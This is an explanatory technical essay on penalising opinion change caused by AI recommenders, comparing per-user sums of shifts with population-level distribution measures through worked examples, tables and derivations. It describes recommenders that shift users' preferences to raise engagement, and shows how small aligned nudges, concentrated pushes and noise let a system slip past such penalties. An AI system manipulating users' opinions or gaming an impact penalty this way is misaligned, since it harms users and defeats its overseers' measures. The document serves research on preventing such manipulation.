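# Penalizing AI-caused opinion change: adding up individual shifts versus measuring the population's distribution of opinion

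## Opinion change as a side effect, and two ways of adding it up

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system makes to the world while pursuing its task but that the task doesn't require. The standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase on its shortest path. Changes in people's opinions can also be side effects. A news recommender designed to pick articles that users will read may leave those users more hostile to a carbon tax than they would otherwise have been. A designer can discourage this with a side-effect penalty, which subtracts a measure of the unwanted change from the score that the system learns to maximize. When the system has many users, the designer must also decide how to turn their opinions into one number. The penalty can add up how far each user's opinion moved, or it can compare the population's distribution of opinion with the distribution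 that would have existed without the system.

### The penalized objective

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behavior with a number, the reward, and adjusting the behavior to increase that number. The reward covers only what the designer thought to include. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the classic diagnosis of the resulting problem, which is that an objective concerned with one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else. A robot rewarded only for speed will break a vase if doing so saves half a second. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but there are too many possible side effects to list them all.

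Hence the idea of a general fine for change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that covers most proposals:

$$R(s) = R_{\text{task}}(s) - \lambda \cdot d(s, b)$$

Here $s$ is the state the world is in, $b$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\lambda$ is a weight of zero or more. The weight lets the system make some changes and not others. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* with a vase and an omelette. Walking around the vase takes the robot only a little longer, so even a modest penalty for breaking it outweighs the time saved by walking through it. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but the large reward for the omelette outweighs the same penalty.

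Choosing $\lambda$ is hard because it has to convert units (for a recommender, points of opinion into clicks) and its useful range can be narrow. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who starts with a high $\lambda$ and lowers it in fixed steps may go directly from a system that does nothing to one that does damage.

*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) still uses this method. Its agents learn to control chosen variables in their environment and are penalized for disturbing the others. The penalty is a weighted distance from the starting state, with zero weight on the variables the skill is supposed to change. A penalty on opinion change has the same form, with users' opinions among the variables the system is not supposed to change.

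### Why charge for a change of opinion

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) point out in *Epistemic Side Effects* that reward in the standard formalism depends on the state of the environment, so most reward functions take no account of what anybody believes. They argue that unwanted changes to beliefs may be more dangerous and harder to avoid than physical side effects such as broken vases, because beliefs are largely unobservable.

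*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) observes that the usual measures of engagement assign no value to a shift in preferences, so a recommender could completely change a user's preferences and still count as performing well while the user kept clicking. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so a system trained for long-run engagement has an incentive to move users toward those. Preferences over content are not quite the same as opinions, but the argument also applies when a user's opinions affect what the user clicks on.

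Almost nobody wants to write a reward for the right opinions, which would be the obvious alternative to penalizing opinion change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the word "delicate" for parts of the world that are both hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They train the system so that it gains nothing by influencing the delicate part, rather than penalizing the influence. They acknowledge that such a system may still shift opinions systematically as a side effect, and their method is safe only if accidental influence seldom does harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues are less confident, and cite studies in which recommenders that did not plan ahead still influenced users in systematically undesirable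 ways. A designer who shares that worry has a reason to penalize the opinion change itself.

But plenty of opinion change is good. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and they propose limiting its size and speed instead of forbidding it. A penalty based only on size treats a correction the same as a deception. Lindner and colleagues describe the same defect in a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste, so it will choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. The reason to use such a penalty is therefore caution. Carroll and colleagues penalize a recommender for departures from a few kinds of shift they consider safe, and they accept that this will sometimes penalize a harmless system.

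### Scores, baselines and individual change

Let a person's *opinion score* be their position on one question, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the carbon tax, 0 could mean total opposition and 100 total support. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), pollsters have used this kind of scale since the 1970s for "thermometer" questions about how people feel toward parties and candidates.

The *baseline* is the score the person would have had without the system's influence, and the *individual change* is the difference, with its sign:

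$$c_i = x_i - b_i$$

where $x_i$ is user $i$'s actual score and $b_i$ the baseline score. Suppose a user goes from 40 to 46 over a year in which public events alone would have taken that user to 45. The individual change is then +1. The other five points belong to the events.

The score on the first day is a convenient baseline because a designer is likely to have it. The standard objection, made in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is that a system penalized for any distance from the initial state will resist change from every source, including nature and other people. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. A robot on its way somewhere else is penalized for irreversible departures from the starting state, so it takes the sushi off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it. A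 recommender with the equivalent penalty would have a reason to hide news of a scandal, because the news could change people's opinions.

According to the summary in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), most methods in this literature instead compare the world with one in which the system takes no action. For opinions, "no action" still has to be defined. It could mean no recommender at all, or a feed of randomly chosen items, which Carroll and colleagues use as an approximation. Kanwal and Tran add that in education the fair comparison may be a human tutor. The same user with the same final score has a different individual change under each of these comparisons.

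### A linked record or two histograms

Survey researchers already have names for the two ways of totaling change. Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, illustrate them with employment. Gross change counts everyone who gained or lost a job, while net change is the overall gain in people employed, whatever the traffic in each direction. For opinion scores the natural versions are

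$$\text{gross change} = \sum_i |c_i| \qquad\qquad \text{net change} = \sum_i c_i$$

If one user's opinion rises 20 points and another's falls 20, gross change is 40 and net change is 0. A survey that returns to the same people can estimate both. Datta and colleagues point out that only net change can be estimated if the survey draws a fresh sample each time.

A *per-user penalty*, computed from each user's change and then summed over users, needs a linked record that pairs each person's later score with their baseline. A *population penalty* needs only two histograms, one showing how many people hold each score with the system in place and one showing how many would hold it without the system, so it doesn't require data on which people changed. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a simple population-level measure, the difference in long-run average opinion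 between a network where 60 percent of users have adopted the AI system and one where nobody has. Researchers have studied both levels. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explicitly contrasts its focus on a population with the work of Carroll and colleagues, which concerns a system and a single user.

The linked record contains strictly more information, since anyone who has it can draw both histograms from it and nobody can go the other way. It is also much harder to get. The designer has to follow the same people over time and cannot easily fill gaps afterwards, because people are poor at reporting what they used to think. (Datta and colleagues invite the reader to imagine being asked for one's opinion of the president's performance on March 1st.)

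Measurement error is also a problem. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) shows that even when researchers question the same people repeatedly, they can reliably identify who really changed only under narrow conditions. In a gross total, the errors add up instead of canceling. If each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, 1,000 people whose opinions never moved will show about 3,400 points of gross change between two readings.

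A deeper problem with individual baselines is that nobody can observe $b_i$ directly, because no one can both use a system and not use it. A designer has to assume a value for $b_i$ or estimate it with a model. The baseline histogram is easier to obtain, because a designer can withhold the system from a randomly chosen group and use that group's opinions to estimate the distribution that everyone else would have had without the system.

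Histograms miss opinion changes that cancel out in the totals, and real populations seem to have many of them. *Opinion dynamics* describes European survey data in which the distribution of opinion varies less from year to year than between countries or topics, while surveys that follow the same individuals find that their opinions frequently shift. Whether this loss of detail matters depends on the designer's purpose. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that a system forecasting demand for an online shop doesn't need to model each customer when broad aggregates would do. An opinion penalty has a different purpose, and a user whose views the system has reversed may not be reassured that someone else's views moved the opposite way.

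### Five patterns with one total

Very different changes in individual opinion can produce the same total. Keskintürk and colleagues give the example of American support for legalizing marijuana, which rose from roughly 35 percent of adults in 2006 to nearly 60 percent in less than ten years. Leaving aside the replacement of older generations by younger ones, the rise could have come from many people shifting slightly, a few switching sides completely, or shifts in both directions that partly canceled out. They are concerned with average change, but the gross total has a similar weakness, as a small invented population can show.

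In this example, one system has 1,000 users, 500 with an opinion score of 40 and 500 with a score of 60. We assume nobody's opinion would have moved without the system, so each starting score is also the baseline, and we assume every score is measured exactly. We consider five things the system might do.

- **A. Common nudge.** Every user moves up 1 point. The two groups end at 41 and 61.
- **B. Exchange.** 25 users go from 40 to 60, and 25 others go from 60 to 40. There are still 500 people at each score.
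- **C. Mean-preserving polarization.** The users at 40 go to 39 and the users at 60 go to 61. The average stays at 50 while the gap between the groups widens from 20 points to 22.
- **D. Offsetting.** 50 of the users at 40 move up 10 points, and all 500 users at 60 move down 1, which brings the average back to exactly 50.
- **E. Concentrated push.** 20 users go from 40 to 90, from mild opposition to strong support. The system leaves the other 980 where they were.

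| Pattern | Users who move | Points moved up | Points moved down | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Common nudge | 1,000 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| B. Exchange | 50 | 25 × 20 = 500 | 25 × 20 = 500 | 1,000 |
| C. Mean-preserving polarization | 1,000 | 500 × 1 = 500 | 500 × 1 = 500 | 1,000 |
| D. Offsetting | 550 | 50 × 10 = 500 | 500 × 1 = 500 | 1,000 |
| E. Concentrated push | 20 | 20 × 50 = 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

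The simplest per-user penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of absolute changes, is $1{,}000\lambda$ in every row, so only the task reward distinguishes the five cases. If turning 20 mild opponents into strong supporters produces a few more clicks than moving everyone by one point, the system scores higher by turning the 20.

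## Penalties that add up each user's change

A per-user penalty requires an estimate of each user's baseline. Carroll and colleagues introduced the method for estimating it. They train a model of how users' preferences change, use it to estimate what each user would have preferred under a harmless recommender, and penalize the actual recommender for the difference. Later designs mostly change how they measure that difference or add it up across users.

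### Estimating preferences that nobody observes

Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item of content as a vector $x_t$. The item's value to the user, which they call engagement, is the dot product $u_t^\top x_t$. In their experiments every vector has length 1 and lies in a plane, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between preference and item. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item at right angles to the preference, and −1 for an opposite item. At each step the recommender shows a slate of items, and the user picks one.

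A real platform records the slates of items it shows and the items users pick, but not users' preferences. To infer preferences, the researchers assume a formula for how people choose: the better an item matches a user's preferences, the likelier the user is to pick it, with some randomness. A neural network uses a user's history to estimate a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice formula turns that distribution into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the picks users made. The formula could be wrong. When the researchers deliberately used a somewhat wrong one, the preference estimates stayed close to the best achievable, but the predictions of picks got worse. Designers can check those predictions against real picks, which can help them notice that the formula is wrong.

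The trained network can simulate a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. In each round, the network predicts a user's preferences, the new recommender offers a slate, the choice formula samples the user's pick, and that pick is added to the history for the next round. A baseline simulation has to start from the user's initial preferences, so a second network estimates them from the user's later behavior.

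Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One, which they call very crude, is the user's initial preferences. The other is the path that preferences would have taken under a feed of random slates. Ideally, they would like to know how a person would develop with access to all content at once and the capacity to process it, but no such person exists to collect data from. A random feed removes the recommender's choices, although in their simulation it also changed people's preferences.

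### From a distance to a training objective

The penalty compares the user's preferences with the baseline preferences through the items the user picked:

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the recommender's policy (its rule for choosing slates), $u_t^{\pi}$ is what the user prefers under that policy, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what the user would have preferred under the baseline, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the randomness in the process. The first product is how much the user values the picked item now, and the second is how much they would have valued it with the baseline preferences.

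The distance that Carroll and colleagues define can be negative, and it depends on what the recommender showed. Suppose a user's preference has moved 30 degrees, from a baseline of 130 degrees to 160. For this same shift, the distance for a step is $1 - \cos 30° \approx 0.13$ if the user picks an item at 160 degrees, 0 if the item is at 145 degrees, halfway between, and −0.13 if it is at 130 degrees.

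The designer subtracts one such distance for each baseline, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, from expected engagement. Each distance contains the engagement term itself, so collecting terms and rescaling (which is legitimate when the two weights add up to less than 1) leaves

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1'\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2'\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right], \qquad \nu_k' = \frac{\nu_k}{1-\nu_1-\nu_2}$$

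with $u_0$ for the initial preferences and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for those under the random feed. The penalty has become a pair of bonuses. The recommender scores well by getting users to pick items that they value now, that they would have valued at the start, and that they would have valued after a random feed. The experiments give the three terms equal weight, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$ in the original penalty.

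### What the penalty did in simulation

The simulated users all start with preferences near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20, and drift toward preferences that the content they expect to see will satisfy. Preferences of 80 and 270 degrees act as attractors because users who hold them choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them, especially at 270. Under the random feed, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted toward one attractor. A recommender that used reinforcement learning (RL) to maximize long-run engagement concentrated the cohort's preferences at the other attractor. A myopic recommender, which looks only one step ahead, had the same effect but less strongly.

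These are total values, averaged over 1,000 trajectories, for recommenders that the researchers trained and scored with access to the simulated users' true dynamics. Small mismatches in the last column are due to rounding.

| Recommender | Value to actual preferences | Value to initial preferences | Value to random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
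| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

For the RL recommender, the penalty cut engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised the sum of the three measures from 6.33 to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues describe the engagement as slightly lower, though a commercial platform might consider the drop large. The rise in the sum is weaker evidence that the penalty worked, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. Better evidence comes from their plots of the cohort over time, where preferences under the penalized recommender stay visibly closer to the two baselines.

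Subtracting columns gives a distance from initial preferences of 7.57 for the unpenalized RL recommender and −0.93 for the penalized one. The negative distance means that users would have valued the penalized recommender's picks more under their initial preferences than under their changed ones, so the penalty term slightly increased the recommender's reward.

A designer with real users wouldn't know their true preferences or be free to experiment on them, so the researchers repeated the training against the learned model. When scored on true preferences, the penalized recommender still did far better than the unpenalized one, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36. When scored by the learned model, however, the unpenalized recommender got 7.17, more than twice its true value. The penalized recommender still ranked higher, but the learned model's estimate of the harm was inaccurate. Simulating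 more users won't average away an error built into the model, because all the simulated users share it.

The experiment cannot separate individual effects from population effects. When a thousand users start with nearly the same opinion and are pushed the same way, the histogram shifts almost exactly as each user does, so a penalty on the histogram might have worked just as well. Telling the two effects apart would require users who start with different opinions and move past one another.

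Carroll and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They built the environment so that an RL recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, which won't happen in every real setting. They also warn that a recommender that only minimized the distance from initial preferences would actively keep preferences from changing, which is undesirable. They mix in engagement and the random-feed baseline to reduce this risk.

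### Squares, budgets and assistants

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, use the same idea in control engineering, but with squared instead of signed distance. They model users who influence one another, hold on to their inner beliefs, and respond to the stance that a recommender shows them. The recommender is rewarded for engagement, which it gets when the stance agrees with the user's opinion. It is penalized for the square of each user's deviation from the opinion that user would settle at without recommendations. Another term penalizes polarization, but it also adds up over users, summing each opinion's squared distance from a neutral zero.

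Their main result concerns how heavy the penalties must be, and a stripped-down case shows where it comes from. Take one user with a neutral baseline and one topic. Let $x$ be the user's opinion and $u$ the recommended stance, with weight $w$ on engagement, $r$ on the strength of the recommendation, and $q$ on deviation and polarization together. The cost at any moment is

$$q x^2 - w x u + r u^2$$

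The recommendation $u = wx/2r$ minimizes the objective, reducing it to $(q - w^2/4r)\,x^2$. If $q$ is larger than $w^2/4r$, this value increases as the opinion gets more extreme. If $q is smaller, the value keeps falling, and the penalty no longer restrains anything. Doubling the weight on engagement quadruples the penalty required. The general condition has the same form, and Mariano and Frasca show by example that when it isn't met, opinions can grow without limit, or no best recommendation may exist. Designers can therefore calculate a minimum penalty weight, which the general literature on side effects mostly lacks. The calculation assumes that the recommender can read everyone's opinion and that the model of influence is right.

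Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, catalog the failures more fully. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) designs recommenders that use only some of the network's opinions and tests them on a simulated network with communities. An earlier design by Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, needs only click data, but it trades off engagement against polarization and does not penalize moving a user away from a baseline.

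Kanwal and Tran would replace the running penalty with a budget. At each moment, they compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under a baseline policy. They accept a system only if the gap never exceeds a cap $\delta_{\max}$ and its sum over time is at most a budget $B$. Influence within both limits is not penalized. They have not trained a system this way, and they caution that when many users influence one another, the problem cannot be reduced to treating each person separately.

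Users can also limit how much their opinions change. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a simulated user who always clicks ends up at a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinion the platform recommends. A user who limits their drift to a chosen tolerance ends up within that tolerance of their original opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the model to platforms that also use friends' influence.

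The closest work on AI assistants seems to reward opinion change rather than penalize it. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a language model to persuade a simulated listener. At every turn, they take three measurements of the listener's internal state and convert them into reward. Reversing the sign would give a per-user penalty, at least for simulated users, but belief change is harder to estimate in real users. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured belief change in 1,035 conversations between people and language models, then asked leading models to predict it. The predictions correlated with the measured changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9 to 25 percent of the variation. Some models also consistently overestimated or underestimated the change.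 A penalty computed from such predictions would be wrong for many users, and the total error from a consistent bias would grow with every user added.

### Whose change counts, and how much

Summing over users is itself a choice. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, set out several alternatives for an agent that finishes its task and leaves the world to others. The agent gets its own reward plus a weighted bonus for how well the others can do from the final state $s'$. If $V(s')$ is the value that one of the others can expect from that state, and $P(V)$ is the probability attached to it, three of their bonuses are

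$$\sum_V P(V)\,V(s') \qquad\quad \min_V V(s') \qquad\quad \sum_V P(V)\min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big)$$

The first takes the expected value over others. The second uses only the value for whoever is worst off. The third caps each value at its level in the initial state $s_0$, so it counts only losses and the agent gains nothing by making someone better off.

In one example, an agent plays with a doll and then has to leave it somewhere for the next agent, who will enter from one of several places. Under the expected-value rule, the first agent moves the doll closer to most of the others. Under the worst-off rule, it puts the doll where the furthest agent has the shortest possible walk. When only losses count, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make things worse for one agent.

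Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues remark that under the losses-only rule, the best plan may still be to cause some harm and do just enough good to offset it. The cap stops gains in one value function from offsetting losses in another. But their framework lets a single value function stand for several people, in which case good done to some can offset harm done to others. The expected-value rule doesn't prevent offsetting in either case.

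They also allow a different weight for each individual, which a designer might use to protect children. But the weights can have side effects. In another example, the agent gives one neighbor so much weight that it builds a fence around that neighbor's garden, and a third agent then has to take the long way around. Comparing people is also difficult, since different agents may gain reward on very different scales. Opinion scores at least share a scale from 0 to 100, but the same five-point move can have different effects. A user who goes from 48 to 53 now supports the tax, while a user who goes from 80 to 85 already did.

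The rules carry over to opinion change if a user's "value" is minus the size of their change. The expected value is then minus the average absolute change, and the worst-off user is the one with the largest change. The rule that counts only losses doesn't carry over directly, because no change counts as a loss when the penalty doesn't depend on which opinions are good. Its shape still applies, though: the penalty is zero up to a limit and equals the excess beyond it. With a limit of 5 points, user $i$ contributes $\max(0, |c_i| - 5)$.

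### Scoring the five patterns

These rules distinguish the five patterns that have the same sum of absolute changes. The table also includes the absolute value of the signed sum, $|\sum_i c_i|$.

| Pattern | Size of signed sum | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squares | Excess over 5 points | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Common nudge | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| B. Exchange | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 750 | 20 |
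| C. Mean-preserving polarization | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| D. Offsetting | 0 | 1,000 | 5,500 | 250 | 10 |
| E. Concentrated push | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 900 | 50 |

In pattern D, for instance, the squared changes add up to 50 × 100 = 5,000 for the users who moved 10 points and 500 × 1 = 500 for those who moved 1 point. Only the users who moved 10 points exceed the allowance, each by 5 points.

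The signed sum is the net change, and it misses B, C and D entirely. The penalty also needs to use the sum's absolute value, because otherwise a system could be rewarded for pushing everybody down. In Carroll and colleagues' distance, the sign depends instead on whether the baseline preferences would have valued the picked items more or less, so two users pushed in opposite directions can both count as positive. But their training averages over users, so a negative distance for one user can offset a positive distance for another.

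Squaring penalizes concentrated change heavily. Moving one user 50 points adds as much to the penalty as moving 2,500 users 1 point each, so a system that must produce a given total change can lower its penalty by spreading that change across more users. The allowance penalizes large changes less heavily, with E scoring only a fifth more than B, but it ignores every change of up to 5 points. A designer might want that because opinion measurements are noisy and any useful system has a lot of harmless influence.

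Penalizing only the largest change protects only the most affected user. Once the system in pattern E has moved one person 50 points, it can move everyone else just as far without increasing the penalty. The rule is also very sensitive to measurement error. With the 3-point reading errors from the earlier example, the largest apparent change among 1,000 people whose opinions never moved will be about 15 points, which is more than the largest true change in A, C or D.

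Penalties based on squares, the allowance or the largest change all rank the patterns in the same order, with E highest, then B, then D, and A and C tied for lowest. Adjusting the exponent or the allowance can't break the tie, because in both A and C 1,000 users move by exactly 1 point. Any penalty that depends only on the sizes of individual changes must give these two patterns the same score, even though one shifts the whole population toward the tax and the other polarizes it. Both scores are low because each user's change is tiny, however many users share it.

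## Why many small nudges in one direction escape the sum

A per-user penalty does little to stop a common nudge such as pattern A, in which every user moves up 1 point, for four separate reasons. Adding up the sizes of the shifts discards their directions. Squares and allowances reduce the penalty on small changes. Measurement noise hides most of what a small nudge adds to the total. And if the designer penalizes each month separately, a long drift is counted as a series of tiny steps.

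### Sizes without signs

Suppose a system moves each of 1,000 users by exactly 1 point, and a coin toss decides each direction. Gross change is 1,000. Net change will usually be within about 60 points of zero, so the average opinion moves by less than a tenth of a point. If the system instead moves everyone up, gross change is still 1,000, but net change is also 1,000 and the average rises by a full point. The per-user penalty counts all 1,000 nudges in both cases, but it doesn't reflect that they all go in the same direction in the second case.

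The gap between random and aligned nudges widens as the audience grows. The net change typically grows with the square root of the number of users if the directions are random, but in direct proportion to the number of users if they agree. Nudging each of a million users by one point typically produces a net change of about 1,000 points in the random case and a million points in the aligned case, yet the penalty is the same in both.

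Reversing the direction of a user's change doesn't alter its size, so all $2^{1000}$ ways of assigning directions to 1,000 users have the same penalty. If articles in favor of the carbon tax get slightly more clicks than articles against it, the system can learn to move everyone toward supporting the tax without increasing the penalty.

Small effects in the same direction can add up to a large one. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) gives the example of a beer advertisement in a subway station. It has little effect on each passenger, but the company will pay for it if that effect multiplied by the number of passengers is worth more than the cost. Similarly, suppose a million users have opinion scores that follow a bell curve centered on 50 with a standard deviation of 20. About 20,000 of them are less than a point below the midpoint. Moving everyone up 1 point takes those people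 across it, and support for the tax rises from 50 to 52 percent. If each person instead moves 1 point up or down at random, about 10,000 people cross in each direction and support stays at 50 percent. Two percentage points could decide a close referendum, but would probably not matter in the places the paper also describes, where one party's advantage is so large that a single vote cannot change the result.

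A designer could keep some information about direction by counting changes in one direction only. Krakovna and colleagues compare a penalty based on the absolute difference, which counts every change, with one based on a truncated difference, which counts only decreases. If a designer truncates the other way and counts only upward changes in opinion, pattern A scores 1,000 and pattern C scores 500, which breaks the tie. But the system can then push everybody down without penalty, so the designer has to know in advance which direction to worry about. Keeping separate upward and downward totals avoids this problem, provided nobody adds them together, because their sum is gross change again.

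### The discount for spreading change thinly

Squaring makes the problem worse, because it makes a common nudge the cheapest way to shift the average. Let $m$ be the average change over $N$ users. Then

$$\sum_i c_i^2 = N m^2 + \sum_i (c_i - m)^2$$

The first term depends only on how far the average moves. The second measures how much users' changes differ from that average, and it is zero only when everyone moves by the same amount. Patterns A and E both raise the average by 1 point. In A, the second term is zero and the total is 1,000. In E, 20 users move 49 points more than the average and the other 980 move 1 point less, so the total is 1,000 + 20 × 49² + 980 × 1² = 50,000.

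The table shows what the same 1-point rise in the average costs when the system divides it among different numbers of users.

| Users who move | Points each | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Now suppose the system gains $g$ in task reward for each point it moves a user upward, and the designer puts a weight $w$ on the squared change. The system's payoff from a user it moves by $c$ points is

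$$g c - w c^2$$

which is largest at $c = g/(2w)$. With $g = 0.02$ and $w = 0.01$, the system moves every user 1 point. It gains 0.02 per user, loses 0.01 to the penalty and keeps 0.01. It would never move anyone 50 points, since that would gain 1 and cost 25. The payoff at the best nudge is $g^2/(4w)$, which is positive however large $w$ is. Doubling the weight halves the nudge to half a point but doesn't eliminate it. The number of users doesn't appear in the formula either, so a system with a million users will make the same choice a million times.

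Small nudges escape the sum because a squared penalty is almost flat near zero. Boyd explains this in *ConvexOptimizationI-Lecture10*, a recorded Stanford lecture, by treating a penalty as a measure of irritation with an error. With a squared penalty, a small error causes so little irritation that reducing it further isn't worth the effort. *Degrading the Grade* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of a policy that penalizes university instructors for deviating from the usual grade. Every instructor's deviation shrinks by the same proportion under a squared penalty, so nobody who started away from the norm ends up exactly on it.

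A penalty on absolute values works differently. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per point, the payoff from moving a user up by $c$ points is $(g - \lambda)c$. The system leaves the user alone if $\lambda$ is greater than $g$, and otherwise pushes the user to the end of the scale. So a high enough linear penalty does stop the common nudge, at least when the measurements are exact. But the rate needed to discourage the largest deviation also applies to small ones, a drawback that *Degrading the Grade* points out for instructors. A designer who sets $\lambda$ high enough to protect the user with the highest $g$ will also penalize every harmless point of influence on everyone else.

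A lower $\lambda$ concentrates the change. Suppose the system earns 0.05 in reward for each point it shifts one user's opinion and 0.02 for each point it shifts another's. At $\lambda = 0.03$, it ignores the second user and moves the first as far as possible. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe in *Convex Optimization* how minimizing a sum of absolute values while meeting a fixed requirement tends to make many of them zero. The linear penalty therefore leads the system to shift a few users' opinions by a large amount instead of spreading small shifts across everyone.

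An allowance is the most permissive option for small nudges. Boyd calls the range below the limit a "free ride" and shows that errors cluster at the limit. With an allowance of 5 points, a system that gains anything from upward movement will move every user at least 5 points. If the penalty for going past the limit exceeds the gain, the system will move them exactly 5 points and incur no penalty. In the bell-curve population, support for the tax would then rise from 50 to almost 60 percent.

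A designer might respond by making the penalty harsher, but harshness toward large changes doesn't help. One of Boyd and Vandenberghe's examples, the log barrier, becomes infinite at a chosen limit $a$:

$$-a^2 \log\left(1 - (c/a)^2\right)$$

With a limit of 10 points, the penalty for a 9-point change is 166 instead of the 81 given by squaring, and a 10-point change is impossible. The penalty for a 1-point nudge is 1.005 instead of 1.

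### What noise does to a small nudge

So far the designer has known every change exactly. In practice, a measured change is the true nudge $e$ plus noise, which includes errors in reading the user's opinion, errors in the estimated baseline, and ordinary fluctuations in what people think. Assume the noise follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. Tsagris, Beneki and Hassani (2014), in *On the Folded Normal Distribution*, give the average absolute value of such a quantity as

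$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{e^2}{2s^2}\right) + e\left[1 - 2\Phi\left(-\frac{e}{s}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. When the nudge is small compared with the noise, this is approximately

$$0.798\, s\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

With $s = 10$, the average absolute change is 7.98 points if the system does nothing and 8.02 points if it moves everyone up 1 point. The nudge therefore adds 0.04 points per user, whereas exact measurement would have added 1. The rest cancels because the nudge increases the measured change from 10 to 11 for a user whose noise is +10, but reduces its size from 10 to 9 for a user whose noise is −10. Over 1,000 users, the nudge raises the total by about 40, while chance alone typically moves it by about 190 from one sample to another.

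Noise also weakens the incentive that a linear penalty creates. Each extra point of nudge adds $\lambda$ to the penalty when measurement is exact, but only $\lambda\,[2\Phi(e/s) - 1]$ on average when it is noisy, which at $e = 1$ and $s = 10$ is $0.08\lambda$. Near zero, the expected absolute penalty is as flat as a squared one. Suppose a designer sets $\lambda$ at twice the gain $g$, which would be more than enough to prevent any nudge if measurement were exact. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, a system that maximizes its expected score will move every user by 6.7 points. Holding the nudge to 1 point would require a $\lambda$ of about $12.5g$.

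Squaring avoids this distortion. The average squared measured change is $s^2 + e^2$, so noise adds a constant, $s^2$, and leaves the incentive unchanged. But the constant is large, which makes a nudge hard to detect. With $s = 10$ and $e = 1$, the nudge raises the average from 100 to 101, and a designer has to distinguish that increase from the random variation in the total.

### How many users it takes to see the nudge

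The difficulty is easiest to gauge by calculating how many users a designer needs before the nudge is two standard errors above zero, or twice the typical chance variation. With that many users, a test with the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect the nudge about half the time.

For the signed average, the standard error over $n$ users is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Setting $e = 2s/\sqrt{n}$ gives

$$n = 4\left(\frac{s}{e}\right)^2$$

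For the sum of squares, the nudge adds $n e^2$ to the total, and the chance variation has a standard deviation of $s^2\sqrt{2n}$. Setting the first equal to twice the second gives

$$n = 8\left(\frac{s}{e}\right)^4$$

Both formulas assume that the designer already knows the noise level.

| Nudge as a fraction of the noise | Users needed, signed average | Users needed, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
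| 0.2 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 80,000 |
| 0.034 | about 3,500 | about 6 million |

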